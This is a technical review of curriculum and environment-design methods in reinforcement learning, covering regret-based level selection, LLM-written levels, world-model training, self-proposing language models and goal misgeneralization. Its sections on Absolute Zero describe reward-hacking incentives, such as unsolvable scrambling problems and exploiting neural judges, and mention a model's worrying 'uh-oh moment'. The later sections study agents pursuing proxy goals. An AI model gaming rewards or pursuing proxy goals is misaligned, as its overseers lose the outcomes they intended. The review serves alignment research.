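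The version they tested in most experiments breaks several of these conditions. In two of the three environments, it replaces low-scoring levels in the buffer with new ones. It also uses a more sophisticated learning algorithm and sometimes scores levels by learnability. Monette and colleagues made these changes because the version covered by the theorem performed worse.

In ten runs per method on Minigrid with 60 walls, where exact regret can be calculated, NCC with regret did much better than the other methods on each student's worst solvable levels. Exact regret made no difference to PLR, so NCC's gain probably depended on how it chose levels as well as on the score.

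The largest improvement was in XLand-Minigrid, but only when NCC used learnability, for which the theorem gives no guarantee. The settings for that environment also had an entropy bonus of zero, although the proof depends on the bonus. The result is therefore evidence for the practical method but not for the theory.

The third environment was Craftax, a complex survival game with graded rewards, where Monette and colleagues extended learnability beyond success and failure. Scoring levels only by how much the student's returns varied did not work well, because returns also varied a lot on levels where the student did very poorly. They therefore multiplied the standard deviation of a level's returns by a factor that is largest when the level's average return is close to the average for the whole buffer. With this score, NCC and learnability sampling performed about equally well and both beat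 PLR, so the gain seems to come from the score and not from the new way of optimizing.

Stagnation would remain even at full convergence. At its best response, NCC's curator weights each level in proportion to *e*^(regret/α). With α = 0.05, the value used in Minigrid, a T-maze with a regret of 0.5 would get about 55 times the weight of a maze with a regret of 0.3, compared with 2.7 times at α = 0.2. Raising α, the weight on the entropy bonus, gives the student more practice on the mazes but also moves the curriculum closer to domain randomization. Beukman and colleagues argue that entropy bonuses in general can reduce stagnation, but that the generator still wastes training on levels from which the student can learn nothing more.

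## Do these methods carry over to large simulated worlds and to language models?

Most of the results so far come from mazes, obstacle courses and racing tracks. DeepMind tried automatic task selection on a much larger scale in XLand, a simulator that builds three-dimensional worlds with ramps, movable objects and other players. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) pairs each world with a goal, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent receives the goal as an input and earns a reward of 1 for each time step on which the goal is met, up to 900 per episode.

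Many random XLand tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. Before training on a task, the system therefore played it ten times with the agent and ten times with a control policy that acted at random. It accepted the task only if three things were true:

- The agent seldom got a high score.
- The agent nearly always beat the control policy by some margin.
- The control policy scored poorly.

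Unlike PAIRED's antagonist, the control policy is one the student has to beat. This requirement excludes impossible tasks, but also possible ones on which the student has made no progress yet. Like POET's filter, this one needs several thresholds, but Stooke and colleagues adapted them during training. They trained a population of agents with different thresholds and periodically replaced weaker agents with copies of stronger ones, slightly altering the copies' thresholds.

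Removing the filter while keeping everything else the same lowered performance by about 65% after 20 billion steps, measured at the tenth percentile of the agent's scores across tasks. Removing the population-based tuning lowered it by only about 20%.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, added hidden rules to XLand. For example, two objects might vanish when they come close together, and a new one appear. The agent could attempt the same task several times and remember what it had tried. The team compared uniform sampling with two curricula. One was a version of the earlier filter, with a control policy that did nothing. The other was Robust PLR, which scored each task by estimated regret on the last attempt, after the agent had had a chance to explore. Both did far better than uniform sampling, and Robust PLR had the larger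 advantage when the agent had more attempts. Each result came from a single training run, which the team justified by the small differences it had seen between runs.

### When most tasks don't fit their levels

Both XLand and the work of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues on task-level pairs vary the goal along with the world. The setting used by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues is much smaller, but it makes it easier to see when a curriculum is needed. They represent a task as a small state machine. For "go to a ball, then go to a red square", the machine starts in one state, moves to a second when the student reaches a ball, and moves to a final state when the student then reaches a red square. Only the last transition earns a reward. The student's network receives both the machine and the student's view of the grid as input.

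The generator draws a level with up to six rooms and, separately, a task with one to five steps. The curator, using either Robust PLR or ACCEL, keeps the pairs with the highest estimated regret. Pairs aren't checked beforehand for solvability, because checking a pair can be as hard as solving it. A pair may be unsolvable, for example, because the right key is in a room that the student cannot reach.

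The scores do this filtering indirectly, because pairs the student has never solved score close to zero and drop out of the buffer. During training, the share of solvable pairs in the buffer rose to nearly 100%, faster with ACCEL than with Robust PLR.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues then changed the generator so that a task could mention only objects present in its level, which raised the share of solvable problems from 2.7% to 83.4%. Agents trained with domain randomization had solved almost none of the test problems before this change. Afterward they solved about 92%, as many as agents trained with the curriculum methods. The curriculum methods' results improved by only 1% to 3%.

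The same curriculum thus accounted for almost all of the performance with one generator and almost none with the other. This fits the earlier maze results, where choosing among random mazes stopped mattering once the mazes had enough walls. A result like "regret beats random sampling" therefore depends on how much effort went into the random sampler. A designer who knows the domain may get most of the benefit from one sensible rule, though such a rule isn't always available.

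ACCEL can edit the task, the level or both, and disabling either task edits or level edits clearly lowered performance. One type of edit guarantees that the new task can be solved on its level. If the student completes the first half of a task and then runs out of time, ACCEL can make that half the whole task on the same level, since the student has just shown that it is possible. These edits were rare in the buffer because the episode has to end partway through a task and the edit has to come first in its sequence.

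Tasks that could branch, offering several routes to completion, were harder even with a curriculum. Robust PLR still did much better than domain randomization, but success on the hand-designed problems fell by about 35%.

### Levels written as programs

Random sampling has a different limitation in Craftax, the survival game that Monette and colleagues also used. The usual methods choose among random seeds, and a seed determines only the terrain. It can put iron closer to the student, but it can't provide a pickaxe or make the monsters weaker. A student that always dies before reaching the second underground floor will get little practice there, whichever seed the curator picks.

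*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* removes this limitation by having a large language model, Qwen3-235B, write each level as a Python program. The program can set the terrain, the student's starting equipment, the strength of the monsters and the goal. The method, DiCode, works in a cycle:

1. It picks a parent from its archive of levels. The student must solve the parent at least half the time, and must solve any existing offspring of that parent less than a quarter of the time. Among eligible levels, the chance of selection is proportional to learnability.
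2. The language model receives a description of the parent and the student's success rates, both on that level and on the individual achievements in the full game. It writes a description of a new level.
3. The model turns the description into code.
4. A short test run discards programs that crash.
5. The student trains on a mixture of new levels, archived levels and the full game, which always gets 20% of the training.

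The language model's weights never change, so it adapts to the student only through the information in its prompt. The prompt also includes instructions to make one small change at a time and to aim at skills that matter in the full game. In an early level, the student had to make iron armour, with workstations and extra resources supplied. Once the student did well, the model wrote a version without that help and with more to achieve.

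About 60% of the programs pass the test run, which checks only that the code works, so a level with an impossible goal would pass. Its success rate would stay at zero, giving the curator no reason to replay it or use it as a parent, but the student would already have trained on it. New levels take up 53% of the training in the rounds that introduce them. Training on an impossible level isn't necessarily wasted, since the student can still earn the game's ordinary rewards there.

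Craftax's ordinary rewards caused another problem, because a student can collect points for simple things such as eating and gathering wood while ignoring the level's goal. The curator then can't distinguish a goal that is too difficult from one the student isn't pursuing. DiCode therefore ends the level when the student reaches the goal and gives a bonus of at least twice the student's recent average return in the full game. In the standard setup, the generator affects only the situations the student meets, but here it also affects what the student is rewarded for.

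The table shows average returns on 1,024 unseen worlds after 2 billion training steps. DiCode had eight runs and each of its variants had five.

| Method | Mean return |
|---|---|
| DiCode | 48.6 |
| Parents chosen at random | 46.4 |
| Smaller language model (80 billion parameters) | 45.9 |
| Smallest language model (30 billion parameters) | 44.4 |
| Language model may choose only the goal | 42.8 |
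| Ordinary training on the full game | 41.6 |
| Language model sees neither the parent nor the student's results | 41.1 |

None of the other methods, including PLR, learnability sampling and domain randomization, beat ordinary training with no curriculum, so choosing terrain by the student's results gained nothing here. The language model's advantage came from changing the starting conditions and the rules, and most of it disappeared when the model could choose only the goal.

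It disappeared completely when the model wrote levels without information about the parent level or the student. Because this variant removed both, the result doesn't show whether the model needs information about the student's performance or mainly needs an earlier level to build on.

Choosing parents by learnability had a smaller effect on the average, but it mattered for the hardest parts of the game. DiCode's student defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes and a gnome archer in 11%. With randomly chosen parents, both rates fell below 1%, and no other method's student defeated either enemy.

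The comparison uses equal numbers of steps, which favours DiCode. On the same hardware, a DiCode run took about 32 hours and ordinary training about 9. DiCode spent nearly half of its time compiling the new programs, and the language model needed four more graphics processors. In 32 hours, ordinary training could have run for about 7 billion steps instead of 2 billion. It might still have failed on the gnomes, but the experiment doesn't test this.

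DiCode also gives up part of the original aim of environment design, since the designer knows the target game and the student trains on it throughout. The results show that generated levels can help a student reach a known target, but they are weaker evidence that such levels can prepare it for an unknown one.

### Training inside a learned simulator

DiCode still needs a working game engine. A world model, which is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what the player will see next, can replace the engine. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained a world model for each of seven Procgen games, using a million recorded steps per game from 200 levels. The recordings came from a mixture of expert, half-trained and random players.

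The world model predicts each image from the previous four images and actions, and a second network predicts rewards and the end of the episode. Güzel and colleagues then froze both networks and trained the student entirely on the networks' predictions. They tested the student on real levels that neither it nor the world model had seen.

This simulator has no list of walls or objects to adjust, so a level is a recorded starting point and a number of steps to simulate. Half the time, the method, IMAC, draws both at random, with the number of steps ranging from 5 to 22. The rest of the time, it uses prioritized level replay to pick a stored level.

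The IMAC curator's score resembles positive value loss, but it sets each negative prediction error to zero before adding the errors up, whereas positive value loss adds them up first and then sets negative totals to zero. In a two-step episode with errors of +0.5 and −0.5 and no discounting, positive value loss is 0 because, from either step onward, the student did no better than it had predicted. IMAC's score is 0.25. IMAC's score can therefore be high just because the student's predictions fluctuate.

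Nothing checks whether the imagined levels can be solved. The starting points come from real levels, but the goal may be more than 22 steps away, and the world model may depart from the game's rules. It might predict a reward that the real game would never give. The student's return would then exceed its own estimate, which raises the score. As a result, the curator could select more starting points where the world model is wrong. Short episodes limit how much such errors build up. Güzel and colleagues also average several reward predictors, and they acknowledge that the quality of the imagined levels depends on how varied the recordings are.

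For each game, the table compares IMAC with the best of six methods on that game that learn directly from the recordings, and with the same world model without a curriculum. The figures are mean returns on unseen levels over three runs.

| Game | Best method without a world model | World model, random starts and lengths | IMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.3 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Ninja | 4.3 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
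| Jumper | 3.9 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Maze | 4.3 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Heist | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Miner | 4.7 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

With random starting points, the world model did about as well as the best method without one. Nearly all of the improvement came when the curator selected what to practise, which raised returns by 16% to 41%. In CoinRun, the curator began to select longer episodes more often late in training, although episode length is not part of the score.

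Each game had only three runs, but the gain appears in all seven games. Each run took about four days on one graphics processor, which is a lot of computation for such simple games.

### A language model that sets its own problems

In DiCode, the language model designs levels for a separate, much smaller student. A language model can also be its own student. Developers often improve a language model's reasoning by giving it problems with known answers and rewarding it when its final answer is correct. This training requires many good problems, which people usually write or select.

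Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had the model write the problems too. Each problem involves a short Python program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The model sees two of the three and has to work out the third. For example, suppose the program squares a number and adds up the digits of the result, so that an input of 14 gives 196 and an output of 16. There are three ways to turn this into a problem:

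- Given the program and the input 14, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output 16, find an input that produces it.
- Given inputs and outputs, write a program that fits them.

When the model proposes a program and an input, Python runs the program on that input, rejects the proposal if there is an error, and otherwise records the output as the correct answer. Python can check an answer to the second kind of problem by running the program on that answer. In the example, 13 is as good an answer as 14, because 13² is 169 and its digits also add up to 16.

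The model therefore has two roles, proposer and solver. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. To reward the proposer, the system has the solver attempt the problem several times and computes its success rate *p̂*:

proposer's reward = 1 − *p̂* if 0 < *p̂* < 1, and 0 otherwise

Badly formatted responses earn −1, and wrong answers in the right format earn −0.5.

Zhao and colleagues call the proposer's reward learnability and compare it with rewards in environment design. When the solver gets a problem right at least once but not always, this reward equals the solver's estimated regret, because the best possible score is 1. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest problem that the solver manages to solve. Rutherford and colleagues used a different formula for learnability, *p*(1 − *p*).

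Zhao and colleagues say that problems of moderate difficulty earn the most. This follows from the small number of attempts and not from the formula itself. If the true success rate is *p* and the solver makes *n* attempts, it fails all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the proposer then gets nothing. The proposer's average reward is therefore

(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table works this out for eight attempts, ignoring the formatting penalties.

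| True success rate | Proposer's average reward | Learnability *p*(1 − *p*) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward peaks at a success rate of about 26%. With 64 attempts, the peak would move down to about 6%, so changing the number of attempts changes the difficulty that the reward favors.

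The regret column also shows why exact regret would be a poor reward here. Every problem that passes the check has a correct answer, so a problem that the solver never gets right has the highest possible regret, whereas an unsolvable maze level has zero regret. A proposer rewarded for regret could write a program that scrambles its input thousands of times and ask for the result, which the solver could hardly work out by reasoning. Giving no reward for problems that are never solved removes this incentive.

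It doesn't remove a milder version. If the question is whether the scrambled number is odd or even, the solver can guess correctly half the time. The proposer would then keep earning about 0.5, because practice doesn't help the solver. This is the same problem as in the T-maze. It would be worse under *p*(1 − *p*), and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* acknowledges this weakness in its own use of learnability. It suggests adding a measure of how fast the success rate is changing, which would be near zero for a guessing game.

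The proposer could also keep submitting variants of one problem that earns a high reward. To discourage this, Zhao and colleagues show the proposer some of its earlier problems and ask for something different. The variants should also earn less as the solver's success rate rises with practice, but this doesn't happen on problems where practice doesn't help.

### What the model learned

Zhao and colleagues trained existing Qwen models further without giving them any problems written by people. The trained model averaged 1.8 points higher on coding and mathematics tests than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of selected problems. Larger models gained more, with the coding versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points.

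The models also improved on problems they had not set themselves. Two 7-billion-parameter versions practised only on programs, but their average mathematics scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Models trained on human-selected coding problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics.

"Zero data" describes only this stage of training, because the models had already learned from a huge amount of human writing and code. That earlier training seems to matter, since the coding version of the 7-billion-parameter model started 3.6 points behind the general version in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. The proposer can write useful problems partly because it had already learned from code, unlike a maze generator that begins with random weights.

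Zhao and colleagues also report that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters occasionally produced worrying reasoning during this training. They call this an "uh-oh moment" and say it shows a need for work on safer training.

### Where the comparison with environment design ends

PAIRED's guarantee applies to separate players at an equilibrium, but in Absolute Zero, one network plays both roles.

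The overall objective also adds the two rewards together. If they have equal weight, the total is 1 however good the solver is, except on problems it never solves. At a success rate of 20%, the proposer's reward is 0.8 and the solver's average reward is 0.2. At 90%, the rewards are 0.1 and 0.9. If the solver's reward had less weight, the total would be higher for a model that failed most of its own problems than for one that solved most of them.

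The training procedure avoids this by giving each response only the reward for its own role, so a solver that failed on purpose would lose reward and get none of the proposer's gain. But both roles share the same weights, so an update that makes the model a better proposer can also help or hurt its problem solving. Separate networks, as in PAIRED, don't affect each other in this way.

The set of possible levels is also less clear. The minimax regret guarantee covers a space of levels that the designer specifies. The space of all Python programs includes the scrambling program and countless similar ones, so worst-case regret over that space would be a poor measure of useful reasoning. The practical goal is good performance on problems that people care about, and the proposer's reward isn't based on those problems.

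The most important difference is that many questions have no definitive way to check an answer. Running a Python program shows what it returns, but no similar test can determine whether an essay is persuasive or an explanation is clear. Zhao and colleagues chose code partly because a model can learn to exploit the mistakes of a neural network that judges its answers.

Another substitute is to have the solver answer the same question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. Suppose the solver attempts a hard problem ten times and gives the right answer four times, the same wrong answer five times and another wrong answer once. The most common answer is wrong, and training makes the solver more likely to give it. The recorded success rate is 50%, so the proposer receives a good reward for the problem. The most common answer is more likely to be wrong on harder problems, so pushing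 the proposer to raise the difficulty also makes the answers used for training less reliable. In a maze, by contrast, the simulator detects whether the student has reached the goal, however hard the maze is.

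## Does a regret-seeking generator change which goal the agent learns?

Even when a simulator detects success perfectly, an agent can learn to pursue a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, the platform game Cobbe and colleagues had used to study memorization. The agent starts at the far left of a level and is rewarded only for collecting a coin, which in the original game is always at the far right. Training on thousands of varied levels teaches the agent to cope with unfamiliar obstacles, but on every level, running to the right-hand end also collects the coin.

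Langosco and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

"Go to the end" is a proxy goal, meaning one that calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal on most training levels but not on some others. Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations. The CoinRun agents kept their skills but used them to reach the wrong place, which is a different problem from an agent losing its skills and getting stuck on the first unfamiliar obstacle.

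When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for agents to collect coins placed anywhere. But to make either change, someone has to suspect that the coin's position matters. In a simulator with hundreds of free parameters, the levels that expose a proxy goal may be very rare, and nobody may know which they are.

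An agent that follows a proxy goal has high regret on exactly those levels, so a process that looks for high regret might find them unaided. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues examined this possibility with two theorems and several experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

### The mouse and the corner

The main example is a mouse in a maze. The mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and in nearly all the training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner. The intended goal is "go to the cheese", and "go to the corner" is a proxy goal.

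Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels by whether the proxy goal can lead the student astray:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal.
- A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is not optimal for the intended goal. If that policy falls more than *C* short of the best return, the level is *C*-distinguishing.

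A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. If the cheese is somewhere else and the mouse can reach it, the maze is distinguishing, because a mouse that runs to the corner and stays there gets no reward. If walls seal off the cheese, the maze is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is, because every policy earns 0, including going to the corner.

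The words "at least one" matter when the cheese blocks the only route to the corner. Eating the cheese ends the episode, so no policy can reach the corner and all policies are equally good at the proxy goal. At least one of them avoids the cheese, so the maze counts as distinguishing, even though in practice a mouse that headed for the corner would run into the cheese.

### How a corner-seeking policy passes

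The first theorem concerns ordinary training on a fixed distribution of levels, as in domain randomization. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share α of the training levels is *C*-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, a larger share, β, is *C*-distinguishing. Training is never perfect, so suppose it can end with any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible.

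If α ≤ ε, at least one policy meets the training standard and is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, but has an average return there more than β*C* below the best possible (Theorem 1).

In this example, α is 1% and ε is 2%. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every maze is solvable, that reaching the cheese gives a return of 1 however long it takes, and that the cheese is always away from the corner in deployment.

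| Policy | Return with cheese in the corner (99% of training) | Return with cheese elsewhere (1% of training) | Average in training | Average in deployment | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |

The corner-seeking policy averages 0.99 in training, within 2% of the optimum, and 0 in deployment. The general proof follows the same steps. A policy that pursues the proxy goal on every level loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α.

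Theorem 1 shows only that misgeneralization is possible. The cheese-seeking policy also meets the standard, and which of the two policies a real network learns depends on which behaviour the network and the learning algorithm favour.

Training for longer should make ε smaller. If training came within 0.5% of the optimum, the corner-seeking policy would no longer pass. But a mouse that fetched the cheese in half of the distinguishing mazes and ran to the corner in the other half would lose only 0.5% on average, so it would still pass even though it would fail half the time in deployment.

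### Why low regret everywhere rules it out

Theorem 2 replaces average return with minimax regret. It guarantees that if a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its average return is within ε of the best under any distribution of levels, including the one in deployment.

The proof assumes that the student can see which level it is in. A single policy can then be optimal on every level, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is 0. A policy whose maximum regret is within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mixture of levels.

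The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so it falls far short of this standard. A generator that maximized regret would choose only mazes in which the mouse fails. The mouse's average return in training would drop from 0.99 to 0, and the mouse could raise it only by going to the cheese.

The generator needs no information about the corner to do this. The same argument applies to any proxy goal that lowers the student's return on at least one level, whether or not the designer has thought of it.

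Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy that comes within ε of the best return under every distribution has a largest regret of at most ε. The two properties are therefore equivalent in a fully visible environment, and Theorem 2 nearly restates what low regret on every level means. The hard part is training such a policy.

A weaker version of the theorem allows for an imperfect generator. If the student's strategy is within ε of its best response to the generator, and the generator's is within δ of its best response to the student, the student's shortfall in deployment is at most ε + δ. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.12. But if the mouse always runs to the corner and the generator has never produced a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the generator achieves a regret of 0 when 1 is possible, so δ is 1 and the bound is too large to guarantee anything.

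The guarantee also weakens when the student cannot tell which level it is in. If the simulator can produce T-mazes, where no student can get its largest regret below 0.5, the student has no incentive to reduce its regret below 0.5 on other levels. The bound for ordinary mazes loosens from 0.02 to 0.52, which would allow the mouse to ignore the cheese half the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the refinement by Beukman and colleagues could deal with this.

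### Three grid worlds

The experiments used 13 × 13 mazes in which each cell was a wall with probability 25%. The student saw the whole maze, as the theorems require. For each of three tasks, the researchers wrote one random generator for ordinary, approximately non-distinguishing levels and another for mostly distinguishing levels. They trained on levels from both generators, mixed in different proportions. The main test used only levels from the second generator, and another test used ordinary levels.

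| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share of distinguishing levels that randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the corner | cheese in the corner | cheese anywhere | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish placed separately | about 1% |
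| Keys and Chests | open chests, each of which uses up a key | collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | about 10% |

The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with shares of 0 and 1 for comparison. The researchers compared domain randomization with Robust PLR, which trains only on replays of high-regret levels, and with ACCEL, which also edits copies of those levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls and the mouse but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

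In both methods, the curator scored each level by estimating the student's regret. One version subtracted the student's current average return on the level from the highest return ever recorded there. The other replaced the recorded maximum with the exact best return. A shortest-path algorithm calculated the best return for the two cheese tasks. For Keys and Chests, a program found it by comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting three keys and opening three chests.

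Students trained with domain randomization followed the proxy goal unless distinguishing levels were fairly common (see the last column of the table). In Cheese in the Corner, Robust PLR and ACCEL both trained students to reach the cheese when only 1% of the random levels were distinguishing, and some versions succeeded with fewer. ACCEL with exact returns was robust in all three tasks at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

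The students that failed these tests still earned high returns on ordinary levels, and as their return on distinguishing levels fell, their success at the proxy goal rose. In the cheese tasks, they ran to the corner or the dish. In Keys and Chests, the researchers counted the keys each student carried, since a level with three chests never requires more than three keys. These checks support the claim that the students were pursuing proxy goals rather than failing for lack of skill.

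By a rough count, ACCEL had very few distinguishing mazes to work with. Training on the cheese tasks lasted 200 million steps, or about 6,100 cycles of 256 parallel mazes with 128 steps each. Domain randomization drew a new batch each cycle, around 1.6 million mazes in total. When 1% of these were distinguishing, the student saw about 16,000 such mazes, and in Cheese in the Corner it still learned to run to the corner. ACCEL's generator produced about as many random mazes, but at the lowest share only about 16 of them would have been distinguishing. ACCEL could store those few, replay them for as long as the student failed on them, and copy them with different walls.

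All the methods had the same number of training steps, but Robust PLR and ACCEL also played levels without learning from them and took about twice as long to run. The extra time alone doesn't explain their advantage. When domain randomization was extended to 1.5 billion steps in Cheese on a Dish, its students gradually stopped going to the dish if one level in 1,000 was a distinguishing level. When such levels were rarer, they still did worse than students trained for 200 million steps with most of the regret-based methods.

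In another experiment, the cheese in the distinguishing training levels was always within a small square around the corner, but in the test mazes it could be anywhere. Robust PLR and ACCEL again raised the share of distinguishing levels, and in some cases this was enough for the students to find cheese far outside the square. Students trained with domain randomization did poorly whatever the size of the square.

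The results also depended on how easy the proxy was to learn. In Cheese on a Dish, the student's input had one grid each for the walls, the mouse and the cheese, and six identical grids for the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the dish grid to make the dish easier to learn about than the cheese. With only one dish grid, even domain randomization was fairly robust at low shares. Adding more made domain randomization much more likely to misgeneralize, while the regret-based methods did about as well with the extra grids as without them. The thresholds of 1% and 10% are therefore specific to these tasks and networks. Other tasks could need more or less, and in CoinRun 2% had been enough.

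Regret-based training did not remove every failure. The researchers tested one student per method and share, moving the cheese through 122 positions in the same maze. Students trained with the more advanced methods found it in more positions, but some students still regularly failed at certain positions.

### When the estimate favours the wrong levels

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated returns did worse than domain randomization. The curator's estimate depends on the highest return any episode has achieved on a level. On levels with ten chests and three keys, a student can hardly avoid finding chests, so the highest return is likely to be close to the best possible. It stays low on levels with three chests and ten keys, because a student that chases keys will seldom open the chests quickly by chance.

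The numbers below are invented to show the effect. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each chest it opens, so the best return on either level is slightly below 3 after discounting.

| Level | Best possible return | Highest return recorded | Student's current average | Exact regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Distinguishing: 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

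The student has much more to gain on the distinguishing level, and the curator would pick that level if it had exact returns. Because it has only estimates, it picks the ordinary level.

ACCEL worsens the effect of this bias by copying the levels the curator picks, so ordinary levels multiply in the buffer. Robust PLR with the same estimate cannot make copies, and the bias harmed it less. Domain randomization ignores the scores, so distinguishing levels at least keep their original share of training.

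This estimate uses the student's measured average return rather than its predicted return, so it avoids the errors that occur when a student cannot tell two mazes apart. The remaining bias is specific to goal misgeneralization. Because the student habitually pursues the proxy goal, it doesn't achieve the record return that would reveal the habit. ACCEL's best results in these experiments therefore depend on a program that can already solve the task, and such programs are rarely available outside small worlds.

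### Creating distinguishing levels from none

Robust PLR can replay a distinguishing level only if the random generator produces one. ACCEL had the same limitation in the main experiments, because its edits never moved the cheese relative to the corner or the dish.

The researchers therefore tested ACCEL with three other kinds of editing. Each edited copy received 12 small changes. In these variants, some changes could alter the type of level:

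- In the constant variant, the last change made the copy distinguishing with probability α, the same rarity as in the random levels, and otherwise made it ordinary.
- In the binomial variant, each of the 12 changes had a one-in-twelve chance of being of that kind, so about 35% of copies kept their parent's type.
- In the unrestricted variant, the last change put the cheese in a random place, or gave the level either many keys or many chests with equal probability.

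The constant variant did worse than the original ACCEL. When it copied a rare distinguishing level, the copy nearly always reverted to an ordinary one, so distinguishing levels could not build up in the buffer. The binomial variant did better than the constant variant but worse than the original. With either regret estimate, unrestricted editing filled the buffer with distinguishing levels even when the random generator produced none, and the students learned the intended goal.

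A designer who can write an editor that moves the cheese could also write a random generator that moves it, and domain randomization would then work too. It did work in the comparison condition where all the random levels came from the distinguishing generator. The practical advantage of unrestricted editing is in simulators with many free parameters. If the editor can change all of them, regret can indicate which changes expose a failure, so the designer doesn't need to know beforehand that the cheese's position matters. The experiments did not test this, because the editor always made the relevant change.

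### Why the worst return gives less protection

A generator trained to minimize the agent's return would also be rewarded for moving the cheese out of the corner, because the corner-seeking mouse gets 0 when the cheese is elsewhere.

But a generator that minimizes the agent's return could do so just as well by walling the cheese in, as the minimax adversary did with the goal. Every policy then has the same worst-case return, so by that measure a policy that always runs to the corner is as good as one that always finds the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy can maximize worst-case return and still earn no more on each of the other levels than the best return possible on the worst level, or than the lowest return possible on that other level if that is higher.

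They also tested this by having the curators in Robust PLR and ACCEL score levels by the negative of the student's return. In Cheese in the Corner, the buffers filled with unsolvable mazes, which made up about 80% of the stored levels for most mixtures, compared with about 18% of ordinary random levels. The students failed to learn the intended goal. They could not reliably reach the cheese even when it was in the corner, probably because they had rarely earned any reward.

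### What training has to supply

Both the theorem and the experiments depend on the simulator being able to produce distinguishing levels for training before deployment, though nobody needs to identify them. If every available level had the cheese in the corner, the corner-seeking mouse would have no regret on any of them, so no way of choosing among them would help. For such cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other approaches, such as having the agent detect unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do.

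They also assume that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels. This is easy to ensure in the grid worlds, where the program checks whether the mouse has reached the cheese. In a richer task, the levels that expose a proxy goal are by definition unusual, and a designer may never have considered what the reward should be there.

Both theorems also measure failure by how far the agent's return falls below the best possible. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that results of this kind cannot distinguish harmful outcomes from merely suboptimal ones. They propose comparing an agent's performance with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. By that standard, the mouse in the corner does no damage, because the cheese would have gone uneaten anyway. Theorem 1 therefore shows that an agent with a proxy goal can lose nearly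 all of the intended benefit, but not that the proxy goal leads to a catastrophe.

### What behaviour reveals about a goal

The experiments measure where students go and what they collect. Several observations show how far these measurements can support a claim about goals.

An agent may reach the right object by accident. In the paper *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on the game of that name with the coin always on the right collected randomly placed coins in 59% of levels, compared with 56% for a baseline agent. The trained agent often got the coin only because the coin was in its path, and otherwise ran on without it. Langosco and colleagues allowed for this by measuring how often an agent would touch an invisible coin.

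We can't tell which goal an agent has learned just from seeing it fail to pursue the intended one. In CoinRun, an agent that has learned to move right behaves the same on normal levels as one that has learned to move to the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to distinguish the two. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the part of the network that predicts future return gave its highest values just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, and those values were the same whether or not a coin was visible. The part that chooses actions and the part that predicts return had learned different proxies, so the agent may not have a single goal.

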